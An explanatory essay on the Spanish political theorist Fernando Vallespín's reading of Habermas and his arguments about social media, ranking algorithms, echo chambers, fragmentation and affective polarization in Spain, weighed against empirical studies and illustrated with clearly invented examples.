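# Fernando Vallespín on Algorithms, Social Media and the Fragmented Public Sphere

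## Vallespín and Habermas's idea of the public sphere

Fernando Vallespín (Madrid, 1954) is a Spanish political theorist who writes about democracy and the media citizens use to discuss public affairs. He is an emeritus professor of political science at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid and a member of the Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas, according to the profile accompanying Ricardo Cayuela Gally's interview *Fernando Vallespín* (2026). He once headed the CIS, the public institute that surveys Spanish opinion, and he coordinated Fundación Telefónica's *TELOS 89* (2011), a magazine issue on social networks and democracy. He wrote a fortnightly column for *El País* from 2000 to 2004 and resumed it at the end of 2008; it became weekly in 2018.

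Vallespín's interest in public debate predates social media. The list of his works in the Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas' *Publicaciones* (2023) includes a 2000 article on "the crisis of public space" and a 2003 chapter on "media democracy". Three of his books bear most directly on the subject. *La mentira os hará libres* ("The Lie Shall Make You Free", 2012) is about appearance and reality in democracy. He wrote *Populismos* (2017) with the political theorist Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán, and in 2019 they published a chapter in English on populism and the restructuring of the public sphere. *La sociedad de la intolerancia* ("The Society of Intolerance") came out in 2021. His study of politics and truth in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which Fernández Leost (2023) reviewed in *Retóricas del Leviatán*, appeared the same year.

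Jürgen Habermas appears throughout the list from 1984 onwards. The German philosopher and sociologist died on 14 March 2026 at the age of 96, as Dege and Braun (2026) reported in *Celebrated philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies aged 96*. Vallespín compared him with the American philosopher John Rawls in several essays, explained him to a general readership in "Habermas in twelve thousand words" (2001), and in 1998 contributed "Una disputa de familia" ("A Family Quarrel") to the Spanish edition of the Habermas–Rawls debate. That title echoes Habermas's own description of his disagreement with Rawls. Vallespín's writing was part of a wider Spanish reception of Habermas that went well beyond the universities, as Velasco (2022) shows in *Habermas en España*.

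Vallespín found in Habermas's work a theory of the public sphere, the settings between private life and the state where citizens discuss common affairs and form public opinion. The theory supports deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions are legitimate when citizens can trace them back to open public argument as well as to votes. Habermas worked on the theory for sixty years and changed it considerably.

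### Habermas's accounts of 1962 and 1992

Habermas first presented the idea in his postdoctoral thesis, published in 1962. A Spanish translation followed in 1981. Fernández Vega (2025) points out in *Problemas de legitimidad democrática en la esfera pública digitalizada* that it moved the "structural transformation" of the German title into the subtitle. Habermas begins in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when merchants, officials and writers met in coffee houses, salons and reading societies. They argued first about books and plays, then about taxes and laws, and periodicals spread the arguments between these groups. In principle, the better argument settled a dispute, whatever the participants' rank. This habit led to a political demand that rulers justify their laws before a public capable of reasoning about them.

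The second half of the book describes a decline. Newspapers became large businesses that lived on advertising. Parties and interest groups bargained with the state behind closed doors and used the press to win public approval for the result. Posada Gómez (2019), in *Esfera pública y opinión pública*, follows this account to its best-known conclusion, in which a public that read and argued turns into one that consumes culture. Habermas blamed commerce and mass media for the ruin of public debate decades before social media existed.

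By 1992, in *Faktizität und Geltung* (*Between Facts and Norms*), Habermas had become less gloomy and more interested in procedure. He wanted to explain how an opinion formed among citizens can become law, and borrowed an answer from the sociologist Bernhard Peters, who pictured the political system as a centre and a periphery with sluices between them. The centre takes binding decisions and includes government and administration, the courts, parliament and the elections that fill it. The periphery includes associations, movements and the media, which can only exert influence. A demand moves from the periphery to the centre through a series of narrow channels and can be stopped at any of them.

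The risks of nuclear power, one of Habermas's own examples, show the sequence. Scientists and activists raise the alarm, groups organize around it, and journalists report on them until the parties can no longer avoid taking a position. Parliament then debates and perhaps legislates. Most of the time the centre runs on routine and none of this happens. The model requires that citizens on the periphery can break the routine when a conflict is serious, by bringing the problem to general attention. Rojas Cárdenas's *El poder y los límites de la esfera de la opinión pública* examines the demanding preconditions for this.

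### What Vallespín takes and what he doubts

Vallespín discussed this model soon after it appeared, in *Sociedad civil y «crisis de la política»* (1996), an article about the sudden popularity of the term "civil society". He calls Peters's version "curious and intelligent" and prefers it to the 1992 account by Jean Cohen and Andrew Arato, who also built on Habermas. In their account, free associations besiege a bureaucratic state from outside. Vallespín thinks this leaves out the channels between the two. With the sluices, the border between society and state moves inside the political system, centre and periphery form a continuum, and citizens who organize and argue are already doing politics. He wants theorists of civil society to accept politics, including its institutions, and warns that praising spontaneous society against the rigid state can turn into hostility to politics.

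Vallespín also accepts the distinction between "system" and "lifeworld" on which Habermas built his social theory. The system consists of markets and administration, which coordinate people through money and power regardless of what they intend. The lifeworld is the everyday background of language, culture and shared norms in which people coordinate by understanding one another. Like Habermas, Vallespín holds that the state cannot supply meaning by administrative means, and that passing on a culture and holding a society together through norms are functions of the lifeworld.

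Vallespín then begins to doubt these distinctions. He complains that each one calls for another and that most are visible only to the observers who drew them. His doubts are sharpest about the attempt to keep the economy out of civil society. That would require a space free of economic interference, and he asks "where?". It would also require separating associations that serve the public interest from those that serve private ones, a task he calls "titanic". He notes that even Habermas had to temper Cohen and Arato's hopes by pointing out that mass media and large agencies, with their commercial interests, are the most prominent feature of the actual public sphere.

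Another reservation comes from Niklas Luhmann, the German sociologist of self-steering social systems, whose work Vallespín had translated. Citizens must be the final judges of what the state does, but they have a limited view of processes such as the economy and the law, which follow their own logic and nobody directs. Vallespín accepts Luhmann's point and says that Habermas did too. Even when people argue openly and well, this limits what public debate can achieve, because none of them sees the whole of what they are discussing.

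His last doubt matters most for his later argument about platforms. Vallespín suggests that "civil society" had become so popular because it allows theorists to represent a divided and diverse public as one thing. The democratic "we" that is supposed to deliberate has no clear outline. He ends by describing a political landscape "marked by pluralism, diversity and fragmentation", which he attributes to parties that have fused with the state, technocratic decision-making, economic globalization, a politics of lifestyles and the breakup of the old ideologies. This was in 1996, eight years before Facebook launched. On his own account, then, the public was already fragmented before platforms arrived, so anyone who argues that platforms fragment it has to show what they added.

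Vallespín also adapts Habermas's vocabulary. By the "colonization" of the lifeworld, Habermas meant that money and administrative power take over areas of life that depend on mutual understanding. In *Democracia y redes sociales*, Martínez-Bascuñán (2021) cites a 2011 text in which Vallespín describes the colonization of politics by the economy, and she explains the term as the illegitimate spread of one kind of rationality into a domain that works by another. The mechanism is close to the one Habermas described, but Vallespín is worried about politics as a whole, including parliaments and governments, whereas Habermas counted state administration among the colonizing forces. This worry fits the concern of Vallespín's book *El futuro de la política* (2000). Ortiz Herrero, in a review headed *Vallespín, Fernando*, summarizes that concern as a double crisis, of the state's power to steer society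 and of its power to hold society together, under institutions that have barely changed since the Second World War.

### The new structural transformation of 2022

At 93, Habermas returned to his first subject, the public sphere, in a short book published in Spanish as *Un nuevo cambio estructural de la esfera pública y la política deliberativa*. In *Habermas y la reconfiguración digital de la esfera pública*, its translator, Velasco (2025), places the book at the intersection of digitalization, populism and democratic decline.

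Habermas holds that democratic debate must be inclusive and well argued. Everyone whom a decision may affect must be able to take part in forming the opinion behind it, and participants must offer reasons, answer objections and draw on reliable information, which gives some grounds for expecting a reasonable result. A process can easily meet one requirement without the other. A closed seminar of experts may argue very well but exclude nearly everyone, while a snap referendum includes the whole electorate but may involve no argument. Democracy needs both, and for much of the twentieth century it relied on the press and broadcasting to expose a mass electorate to fairly well-tested arguments.

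Platforms upset this arrangement. A newspaper has few writers and many readers. It pays people to choose subjects, check claims and edit copy, and its publisher answers for the result to readers and, if necessary, in court. A platform connects users to one another and lets any of them publish. The company does not commission or edit their posts, or answer for them as a publisher would. Its ranking algorithm decides which posts each user sees and in what order, but ranking a post does not mean that anyone has vouched for it. Platforms therefore seem to strengthen the first condition, because people no longer need an editor's consent to speak in public, but they remove the people whose job was to uphold the second.

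Habermas compares the rise of digital platforms with the invention of printing. Printing made everyone a potential reader, but centuries passed before nearly everyone could read. Platforms have made everyone a potential author, and he expects that people will have to learn that role too. The comparison is more hopeful than his reputation on this subject suggests, since people did learn to read. Cid Ramírez (2025), in *Habermas y las transformaciones estructurales de la esfera pública*, is more pessimistic and describes the digitalization of the media as a "de-enlightenment" of public opinion. Meanwhile, Habermas holds that a democratic constitution obliges the state to maintain media that make inclusive and reasoned debate possible. Carriquiry (2022), in *Pensar con Habermas, después de Habermas*, therefore argues for strengthening the quality press, partly with public money.

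Vallespín had reached a similar diagnosis five years earlier, if an industry association's summary of one of his talks is accurate. In DigitalES's *The digital revolution has created a fierce fight for the care market* (2017), where "care" is a mistranslation of *atención* (attention), he observes that speakers and audiences have multiplied until nobody can tell them apart, and that those in power and the traditional media have lost their authority. He calls the result a general crisis of intermediation. This crisis extends beyond the loss of editors to parties and parliaments, which also select and connect citizens' demands, so in the terms of the 1992 model it affects the sluices themselves.

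Vallespín was less worried in his earlier work. In *La nueva comunidad virtual* (2009), he pointed out that people on the internet can belong to several groups at once without having to choose between them. People with such overlapping memberships are hard to confine to an echo chamber, a group in which people mostly hear views they already share. In the title of his introduction to the 2011 magazine issue, he asked whether social networks brought democracy "a qualitative change."

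### Did such a public ever exist?

Historians and philosophers have argued since long before the internet that the reasoning public of the coffee houses is a legend, so it cannot have been lost. Women, servants and labourers were mostly absent from the coffee houses, and many of the men present had property to protect. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1990 that the excluded formed their own publics, in conflict with the official one, so there was never a single conversation. Salas González and Corcho Hernández bring together further critics in *Críticas a la teoría de la esfera pública de Jürguen Habermas*, including Chantal Mouffe and John B. Thompson. Mouffe argues that the search for rational agreement hides the conflict that politics consists of. Thompson objects that conversation between people in the same room is a poor standard for judging print and broadcasting.

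Much of this is historically accurate, and Habermas conceded a good deal of it. His 1962 book mentioned a "plebeian" public sphere but set it aside. Carriquiry (2019), in *De la «esfera pública plebeya» a las esferas públicas en plural*, traces how Habermas came to write of public spheres in the plural in his mature theory and to include social movements and popular culture.

The defence of the ideal rests on what people commit themselves to when they argue, not on the coffee houses. Gil Martín (2006), in *Racionalización de la esfera pública*, writes of idealizations that are both counterfactual and unavoidable. Anyone who tries to convince others with reasons has to assume that reasons can decide the matter and that nobody is excluding a relevant objection. These assumptions are usually false to some degree, but a person who openly dropped them ("I am right because I have shut my critics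 up") would no longer be arguing. Similarly, no court has ever been perfectly impartial, but everyone understands that a judge who takes bribes is worse than one who does not, because courts claim to offer impartiality. The standard gives a direction for improvement and allows us to compare imperfect cases. It also helped women and workers who had been excluded from the public, because they could appeal to its professed openness when they demanded a hearing.

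This reply seems sound to me, but it proves less than defenders of the ideal sometimes want. It justifies calling today's debate poor, but showing that debate used to be better takes historical evidence from at least two dates. Habermas's two conditions make the comparison more exact. London in 1750 does badly on inclusion. In a European democracy in 1975, newspapers and a few television channels reached almost everyone, but very few people could speak through them. Today far more people speak, but probably a smaller share of what they read has been checked by anyone. These three cases don't show a steady decline, so anyone who says that something has been lost has to say which condition got worse and since when.

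Vallespín is less open to criticism here than someone nostalgic would be, because the public he described in 1996 was not unified. But when he spoke of a "crisis" of public space in 2000, he still implied that it had once been in better condition. The title of a chapter he published in 2012 frames the matter in a way that is easier to defend, as a question about how much deliberation is possible in contemporary democracies.

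## How platforms are said to break up public debate

If the public was already divided in 1996, platforms can only have divided it further or differently. The usual account of how they did so has four steps. Platforms earn money by holding people's attention and selling access to it. Their ranking algorithms therefore favour posts that hold attention. As a result, users see different material from one another, and more of it is emotional. Citizens then no longer see the same issues and facts, and have little left to deliberate about together.

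Vallespín argues for some parts of this account and assumes others. He says most about attention and the loss of a common world, and least about the software that would connect the two.

### Attention and the harsh column

In the 2017 talk that DigitalES summarized, Vallespín describes a market in which thousands of people compete for followers on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. He says citizens have lost their "common public world" because versions of reality have multiplied. The press used to act as gatekeeper and decide what counted as news. Subjects also age faster, and a trending topic no longer lasts an afternoon. This explanation depends on many speakers and weak editors, and Habermas gave the loss of editors a similar role in 2022. It doesn't require a ranking algorithm, since a platform that showed every post in order of arrival would have the same effect.

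Vallespín (2021), in *La sociedad de la intolerancia*, describes a more detailed mechanism, drawn from his own work as a columnist. A column that attacks one camp in black-and-white terms is shared widely on social networks. Far fewer people share his columns when he hedges, criticizes both sides or goes into technical detail. Newspapers keep the writers with the most readers, which gives writers a reason to pick fights, since most of them have insecure jobs. Taking sides also protects them, because a partisan gets applause from one camp, while a writer who stays in the middle gets abuse from both. He admits that the applause is hard to resist. He thinks this "perverse incentive" increases polarization.

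He gives no figures, so this is one columnist's impression of his own readership, though a newspaper could check it against its traffic data. The incentive involves readers, writers and employers, and he does not mention ranking algorithms in the introduction, where he describes it. Algorithms may help a harsh column spread, but readers who forwarded it by hand would reward the writer in the same way.

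Vallespín says less about the loss of common facts. He sees a "worrying inability" to describe the world in terms objective and shared enough for people to negotiate their disagreements, and he blames the new conditions of communication that came with the digital medium. He asserts this link more than he argues for it. He also leaves aside the causes of the wider decline in tolerance, although he suspects technology, globalization and the inequalities of the neoliberal economy. The book opens with two incidents involving governments, and platforms play no part in his account of either. A minister accused the officials who had banned a march during the pandemic of "criminalizing feminism", and days later the Madrid regional government barred her from speaking at a school, saying that pupils must not be indoctrinated.

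Vallespín raises an objection to his own view: people may always have insulted one another, and social networks may merely reveal opinions that newspapers and pollsters used to filter. He grants much of this but replies that tolerance concerns how people treat those they disagree with, which is separate from whether everyone may speak. The reply makes his worry clearer, but it can't show that people have become less tolerant, and he concedes that no empirical studies cover every aspect of tolerance.

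### What changed after 2011

In 2009 Vallespín spoke hopefully about overlapping groups online. He followed the 2011 magazine issue with a second dossier in 2015, which the Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas lists as "The management of democracy in the digital environment". In 2011 he had asked whether there was a "qualitative change", and by 2017 he was stating that there was one, in attitudes to lying. He said that lying used to have consequences for the liar, but now nobody minds a lie from their own side. He still called the technology ambivalent, comparing it to a sword that can defend or murder.

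Vallespín sounds more worried in *Un momento de cambio socio-político vertiginoso. ¿Hemos entrado en una Nueva Era?* (2025), which he presents as loose reflections for debate. The paper opens with "doomscrolling", the compulsive consumption of bad news, and he writes that alarm often keeps people from stopping to think. Here the compulsion is the reader's, and the events are themselves alarming, beginning with the decline of American democracy.

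According to the abstract of a lecture he gave that December, published in Aspen Institute España's *Polarization, New Technology and the Threat of the New Authoritarianisms* (2025), new ways of manipulating and stimulating public opinion are among the main causes of polarization. The abstract also describes the large platforms as centres of power through their control over the circulation of information. The second claim comes closest to the step about ranking algorithms, because a company that controls circulation controls what people see, but the abstract does not explain how that control works.

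So his emphasis has moved from what users can do, to what competition does to writers, to what platform owners control. It may have moved again, because according to the headline of Cayuela Gally's August 2026 interview, he says that polarization in Spain runs from the top down and that someone constructed it. If "the top" means party leaders, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds drove citizens apart, though it fits the two incidents at the start of his 2021 book.

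### How a ranking algorithm orders posts

A common kind of ranking algorithm estimates how likely a user is to react to each available post. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen and adds up the results. When Twitter published part of its code in 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes.

In an invented example, a platform has three posts to show one user and scores each one by adding its click rate to five times its reply rate, both in percentage points.

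| Invented post | Predicted click rate | Predicted reply rate | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician insults the supporters of a new rent law | 8% | 6% | 8 + 30 = 38 | 1 |
| A clip from last night's football match | 20% | 2% | 20 + 10 = 30 | 2 |
| An economist explains what the rent law would change | 10% | 1% | 10 + 5 = 15 | 3 |

The user is more likely to open the economist's post than the insult, but the insult comes first because she will probably reply to it. This can happen without anyone at the company liking insults. If the company removed replies from the formula, the football would come first, then the economist's post, then the insult.

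If the platform has the same posts for a man who follows sport and never responds to anything about politics, it shows him football first. When there is enough sport to fill his screen, he may close the app without learning that there is a rent law. The same formula that shows the other user angrier political posts can therefore show him none.

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) measured the first of these effects in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for several hundred users in 2023 with those they would have seen in chronological order. More than half of the political posts in the chronological feed (52%) already expressed anger, and the algorithm raised the share to 62%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

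### Opposing views and separate issues

"Echo chamber", "filter bubble" and "fragmentation" mean different things, though writers often use them interchangeably. Two hypothetical pairs of citizens illustrate the differences.

Suppose Marta and Luis both follow the debate over a rent law on social media. Marta reads only tenants' groups and Luis reads only landlords, so each is in an echo chamber. Marta is also in a filter bubble if she follows both sides but the platform stopped showing her the landlords' posts because she never clicked on them, though not if she chose to follow only tenants' groups. A researcher can find out which happened by comparing her feed with everything posted by the accounts she follows.

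Elena also follows the rent law, but she reads both tenants and landlords. Pablo follows a dispute over irrigation and reads both farmers and environmentalists. Neither is in an echo chamber or a filter bubble, and both would score high in any study of exposure to opposing views. Yet they follow no issue in common, so they are a clear case of fragmentation. Marta and Luis are also fragmented insofar as they rely on different facts and arguments, but they still argue about the same bill.

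Vallespín's regret over the loss of a common public world applies to Elena and Pablo at least as much as to Marta and Luis. When editors decided what was news, people shared a list of subjects, whatever they thought about them. Most of the research, however, has looked for cases like that of Marta and Luis.

Research has found fewer echo chambers and filter bubbles than the metaphors suggest. *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation* (2022), a literature review by Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues, reports British estimates that between 6% and 8% of the public are in partisan online news echo chambers. It found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. Search engines and social networks tend to make people's news slightly more varied, because users come across outlets they would not otherwise have visited. Where echo chambers exist, it is mostly because a small, very partisan minority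 choose them.

Such results depend heavily on method. In *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021), Ludovic Terren and Rosa Borge-Bravo reviewed 55 studies. All the studies that found clear evidence of echo chambers used digital traces, such as records of who shares whose posts, while all those that found none relied on what people said about their own habits. Faulty memory may explain some of the difference, but both kinds of study can also be right. For example, a woman who shares only her own party's posts on one platform may also watch the public broadcaster's news every evening, which the platform's data won't show.

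Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied what people saw on Facebook in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For the median American adult user in 2020, about half of all content came from politically like-minded sources and about 15% from opposing ones, so exposure was lopsided but still included opposing sources. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political. A user who mostly sees football clips may therefore be more typical than one who mostly sees politics, though many newspaper readers also skipped the politics for the sports pages.

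There is less evidence on shared attention, and it does not support Vallespín. In *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?* (2017), Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen measured the overlap between news outlets' audiences in six countries. The overlap was high, and they found little support for the idea that online audiences were more fragmented than offline ones. Spain was less fragmented than Denmark or the United Kingdom. But they measured overlap by outlet, and two people who visit the same newspaper's website can read entirely different articles. Their data also predate TikTok. The claim that citizens have lost their common issues has therefore been tested less well than the claim that they live in bubbles.

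### Who does the dividing?

Manuel Arias Maldonado, a political scientist at the University of Málaga, thinks people blame the internet for too much. In Letras Libres (2017), he asks whether Donald Trump really won because he had a Twitter account, and whether the generational divide over Brexit would exist without Facebook. He doubts that facts counted for more than emotions in past democracies. He points out that populism is older than the internet, but accepts that direct contact between leaders and followers strengthens it. He also warns against treating social networks as the whole of digitalization.

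This criticism mostly does not apply to Vallespín's 2021 book, where he leaves the causes open and names economic ones alongside technology. It applies more to his 2017 remark that lying once carried a penalty, because he compares two periods without offering evidence about either. It applies even more to the 2025 abstract, which lists the manipulation of opinion as one of the main causes of polarization. Supporting that claim requires comparing the effect of manipulation with that of other causes.

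In *Los altavoces son algorítmicos, pero la voluntad es humana* ("The Loudspeakers Are Algorithmic, but the Will Is Human"), the sociologist Sandra González-Bailón and the journalist Jordi Pérez Colomé say that social networks "sometimes" lock people in bubbles. They argue that algorithms radicalize people much less than most of us believe, and that platforms amplify disinformation mainly where there is already a demand for it. They focus on active minorities and treat technology as secondary, with cases that range from Chiapas and the protests in Leipzig to TikTok.

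There is good evidence that a few people do most of the talking. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. The invented ranking example is also compatible with their argument, because the predicted reply rates are based on users' past behavior. If people ignored insults, the formula would soon rank those insults last. Still, amplification helps a minority reach more people, as acknowledged in the book's own title. The disagreement with Vallespín is then about how much amplification adds. Milli and colleagues put the increase in anger in political posts at ten percentage points on one platform in 2023.

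### A platform without personalized ranking

For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam built an artificial platform with 500 simulated users and no software to predict what each user would react to. Each user was a language model, a program that generates text, with a profile based on American election survey data that included age, party and interests. Users could write posts about the news, repost one another's posts and follow one another. They saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. Strangers' posts were more likely to appear if others had reposted them often.

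After thousands of actions, the platform had developed three familiar faults: users mostly followed members of their own party, a small elite held most of the followers and reposts, and more partisan users had slightly more of both. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies: showing posts in chronological order, making dominant voices less visible, adding posts from the other party, promoting posts that appealed across party lines, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding users' profiles. The improvements were modest, and some remedies reduced one fault but worsened another. Chronological order, for example, spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme posts.

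Their explanation begins with users reposting things that provoke an emotional reaction. A repost introduces the original author to strangers, some of whom become followers. These reactions therefore spread individual posts and also shape the network that determines what everyone sees next.

The experiment is limited because language models learn from human writing, much of it online, and may reproduce a stereotype of partisan Americans. The basic version still favoured popular posts, so the chronological version is the cleaner test. The simulation also cannot show that ranking is harmless on real platforms, where Milli and colleagues found that it adds anger. But it suggests that echo chambers and an advantage for partisans can arise without personalized ranking. The usual four-step account is therefore too simple, because ranking may worsen a pattern that it did not create.

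Vallespín doesn't discuss these findings in the texts above, but a reply can be inferred from them. His argument would lose little if he gave up the idea of sealed bubbles. The columnist of 2021 who takes abuse from both camps lives in a public where opponents constantly hear one another and respond with contempt. Vallespín's account of the harsh column also resembles the simulation. In both, people pass on what provokes them and whoever provokes them gains an audience, and neither process requires a personalized feed.

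If reposting and following are enough to produce these faults, however, then the platforms' control over circulation, which Vallespín stressed in 2025, explains less than he suggests, and new rules for ranking would fix less. He would also have to show that citizens have lost their common issues. Spain has unusually good data for testing this, because the CIS survey institute has asked Spaniards for decades to name the country's main problems. If platforms have broken up the common agenda, the answers should have spread over more problems since about 2010, and spread most among people who get their news from social networks.

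## From divided debate to weaker representative democracy

A common agenda matters for elections as well as for debate. A voter has one vote every few years to cover hundreds of issues. Parties make the choice manageable by combining demands into programmes, parliaments bargain over those programmes, and newspapers report which promises a government kept. These intermediaries depend on enough people paying attention to the same things. Suppose a candidate uses targeted adverts to promise tenants a rent cap and to promise landlords that there will be none, and each group sees only its own adverts. Voters cannot notice the contradiction until someone shows both promises to both groups, as political reporters used to do routinely.

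Vallespín thinks divided debate reduces the consequences of lying, turns opponents into enemies and lets leaders do without parties and the press. He makes these points in several texts written over a decade, and he blames platforms more in some than in others.

### Lies that no longer cost trust

In *La mentira os hará libres* (2012), Vallespín argued that politicians hardly needed to lie outright any more, because they could mislead people by describing the world in terms that suited their party. For example, one side might call a rent cap "protection" and the other "expropriation" without either stating a false figure.

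After the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, Vallespín said in *Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán y Fernando Vallespín Oña conversan sobre la situación política global* (Martínez-Bascuñán and Vallespín Oña, 2016) that he had not gone far enough in the book. He had foreseen the power of social networks and the return of emotion to politics, but not that people would accept direct, barely disguised lies. He thought voters, particularly in English-speaking countries, used to punish such lies.

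He suggests this is because news on social networks serves more to "create community" among the like-minded than to inform them, and such a community needs a clearly defined adversary. People share a story because it helps their side, so proof that it is false gives them little reason to turn against whoever told it. DigitalES reported that in his 2017 talk he also said people find it hard to give up emotional opinions because those opinions have become part of their identity.

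An American experiment supports part of this. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people corrections of false claims that Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate, so the two sides could still agree on a fact. But his supporters liked him no less for getting it wrong. The experiment cannot show whether voters punished liars more in the past.

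### From pluralism to tribalism

In his 2021 book on tolerance, Vallespín proposes that the slow erosion of liberal political culture may be the most notable part of the crisis of democracy. Populist strongmen benefit from this erosion, but he does not consider them the main threat. He points out that tolerance requires disagreement, since nobody has to tolerate what leaves them indifferent, and that a tolerant society can therefore be full of quarrels.

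Vallespín argues that tolerance declines when pluralism turns into "tribalism". Opinions harden, become moralized and are closed to criticism. For example, figures can disprove the prediction that a rent cap will reduce the number of flats on the market. But if people treat supporting the cap as a sign of decency, or opposing it as a sign of loyalty, the figures no longer matter much, and a person who cites them seems to be attacking the group.

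Vallespín fears that this leads to a "post-liberal" society, where independent courts and free media still stand but people have begun to question the culture that supported them. He distinguishes this from an illiberal society, where the government has already curbed the courts or the media, but concedes that the distinction is artificial. The distinction also makes his thesis hard to test, because independent courts and a free press are no evidence against it. Surveys could help by asking the same people over several years whether they accept their opponents' right to govern, teach or speak.

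Vallespín treats polarization as a symptom that accompanies intolerance but does not explain "the whole illness". A fall in polarization would therefore not satisfy him if people still treated dissent as a moral failing.

### Leaders who go directly to their audience

In the 2017 talk, Vallespín said that social networks had turned a democracy of parties into a democracy of audiences. The French political theorist Bernard Manin had described "audience democracy" in the 1990s, in *The Principles of Representative Government*. In a party democracy, people vote for the party of their class or church, and the party's members and newspapers connect them with its leaders. In an audience democracy, leaders speak to voters directly and choose the issues on which to divide them, while voters react like the audience at a play. Manin attributed the change largely to radio and television, so it began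 before social networks, though they may have taken it further.

Vallespín's own contribution is about the loss of authority, which in the 2016 dialogue he extends to everyone whose position used to command respect. Students with laptops can check what a professor says during the lecture, and newspapers compete with material that almost nobody has verified. People conclude that they don't need many "mediators", just as they don't need an agent to book a trip. He also thinks politicians and experts brought some of this on themselves through a technocratic style of government remote from people's needs.

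Vallespín's main example of failed mediation is Trump's nomination in 2016. He blames party primaries and the media, which should have filtered out such a candidate, and suspects that the trouble began when the Tea Party took over the Republican Party. Social networks explain little of this. Primaries had taken the choice of candidate away from party officials in the 1970s, and television channels broadcast Trump's rallies at length because they attracted viewers. The press helped him reach the public even as he attacked it. González Urbaneja (2021), in *Cómplices de una polarización destructiva*, describes a similar reversal in Spain, where politicians used to pursue journalists for coverage and journalists now pursue politicians for a striking quote.

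Vallespín was more confident about Europe. He thought Germany was immune to populism and didn't expect the far-right AfD to do very well in 2017. The party won 12.6% of the vote that year and entered the federal parliament for the first time, and in 2025 it came second with 20.8%. He also worried that established parties were already borrowing the populists' arguments and rhetoric.

The dialogue also contains an explanation of the crisis of representation that does not depend on social media. Governments cannot control cross-border markets alone, but parties still have to promise that they will. Voters then feel cheated, as Vallespín says Greeks did after Alexis Tsipras's promises. Politicians can hide their lack of an answer by setting "us" against "them", looking for scapegoats and stirring up resentment of elites. If this is right, a country without social media would still have a problem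 of representation, and its leaders would still have a motive to divide the public.

### Two kinds of polarization

Ideological polarization is the distance between the political opinions of opposing groups. Miller Moya (2025), in *La polarización ideológica en España*, also includes the distance between the groups' political identifications, such as left and right. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between opposing groups. Orriols (2021) defines it as the emotional distance between people's affection for those who share their political ideas and their rejection of those who do not.

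The ideological and affective gaps between parties can change separately. Suppose the voters of two parties place themselves, on average, at 4 and 6 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and do the same ten years later. The ideological gap is still 2. Over the same period, they keep rating their own party at 75 out of 100, but their rating of the other party falls from 40 to 15. The affective gap has grown from 35 to 60.

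According to Miller Moya, ideological polarization in Spain follows patterns similar to those in other countries. Orriols reports that Spaniards were more affectively polarized in 2021 than two decades earlier. He warns that such hostility reduces cooperation between citizens, trust in institutions and the legitimacy of governments, and can even paralyse institutions. Polarization affects representation most directly by discouraging agreements between parties, because a party whose voters detest the other side can lose much of their support by making any agreement with it. In *Introducción*, Crespo Martínez and Rojo Martínez (2026) also link hostility to declining trust in institutions.

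Hostility also grows when people are wrong about who their opponents are. González Urbaneja cites a 2018 survey in which American Democrats believed that 44% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2%. Republicans thought 38% of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was 6%.

The polarization Vallespín describes is mostly affective, though he does not use that term in the introduction to his 2021 book. There he describes insults, visceral attacks and a loss of respect. He also describes opinions hardening, which is a different process because people can become more certain of a view without moving further from their opponents. The 2016 dialogue's point that online communities need an adversary also concerns affective polarization, as does a passage quoted by González Urbaneja, in which Vallespín complains that disagreeing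 about the future is no longer enough and politicians now open "the trenches of the past". The abstract of his 2025 lecture and the headline of his August 2026 interview mention polarization without specifying the kind.

### Polarization "from the top down"

In the headline of Cayuela Gally's interview, Vallespín says that Spain's polarization was constructed from the top down, but he does not say by whom. He could mean the platform owners whose power worried him in 2025, but he more likely means party leaders, since in 2016 he had explained why politicians without answers resort to "us" and "them".

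Spain has many examples. Before the general election of July 2023, the right used two slogans that Rizzi (2023), in *Anatomía de una estrategia de polarización*, sees as clear cases of affective polarization. One was "repeal *sanchismo*", after the Socialist prime minister Pedro Sánchez, and the other was a choice "between Sánchez and Spain". The second makes a vote for the government a vote against the country, whatever the government's policies. Sánchez in turn spoke of raising a "wall" against the right when he sought parliament's confidence that November.

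Even if Vallespín means party leaders, platforms may still spread the quarrels that politicians start. They may also influence politicians before the quarrels begin. If a deputy's careful speech gets 200 reposts and an insult gets 20,000, the deputy has a reason to prepare another insult. Vallespín described the same incentive for columnists.

The sociologist Pau Marí-Klose made this argument about the media in general when he was a Socialist member of parliament. González Urbaneja reports that Marí-Klose thought it inconceivable that politicians would stay calm and constructive while the media rewarded noise and conflict. A politician has an obvious interest in blaming the media, but González Urbaneja, a journalist, accepts that his profession is complicit. He rejects the excuse that the media just give the public what it wants, because they decide what to offer. On this view, polarization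 does come from the top, but leaders are partly responding to what the media reward.

Evidence on timing could help separate these accounts. Letras Libres (2020) distinguishes polarization between parties, between party elites and between voters. If polarization began with leaders, elites should have moved apart before voters did, and hostility should have risen even among people who don't use social media. If it began with social media feeds, heavy users should have changed before everyone else. The comparison is difficult in Spain because between 2015 and 2019 the country had four general elections, several new parties in parliament and a crisis over Catalan independence, just as social media was becoming part of everyday life.

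Miller (2024), in *La polarización cotidiana en España*, asks whether Spanish society is polarized outside politics and notes that researchers have barely explored the question. If supporters of rival parties got on well as neighbours and colleagues, Vallespín's statement would be more plausible but not proved, since feeds could also create hostility confined to politics.

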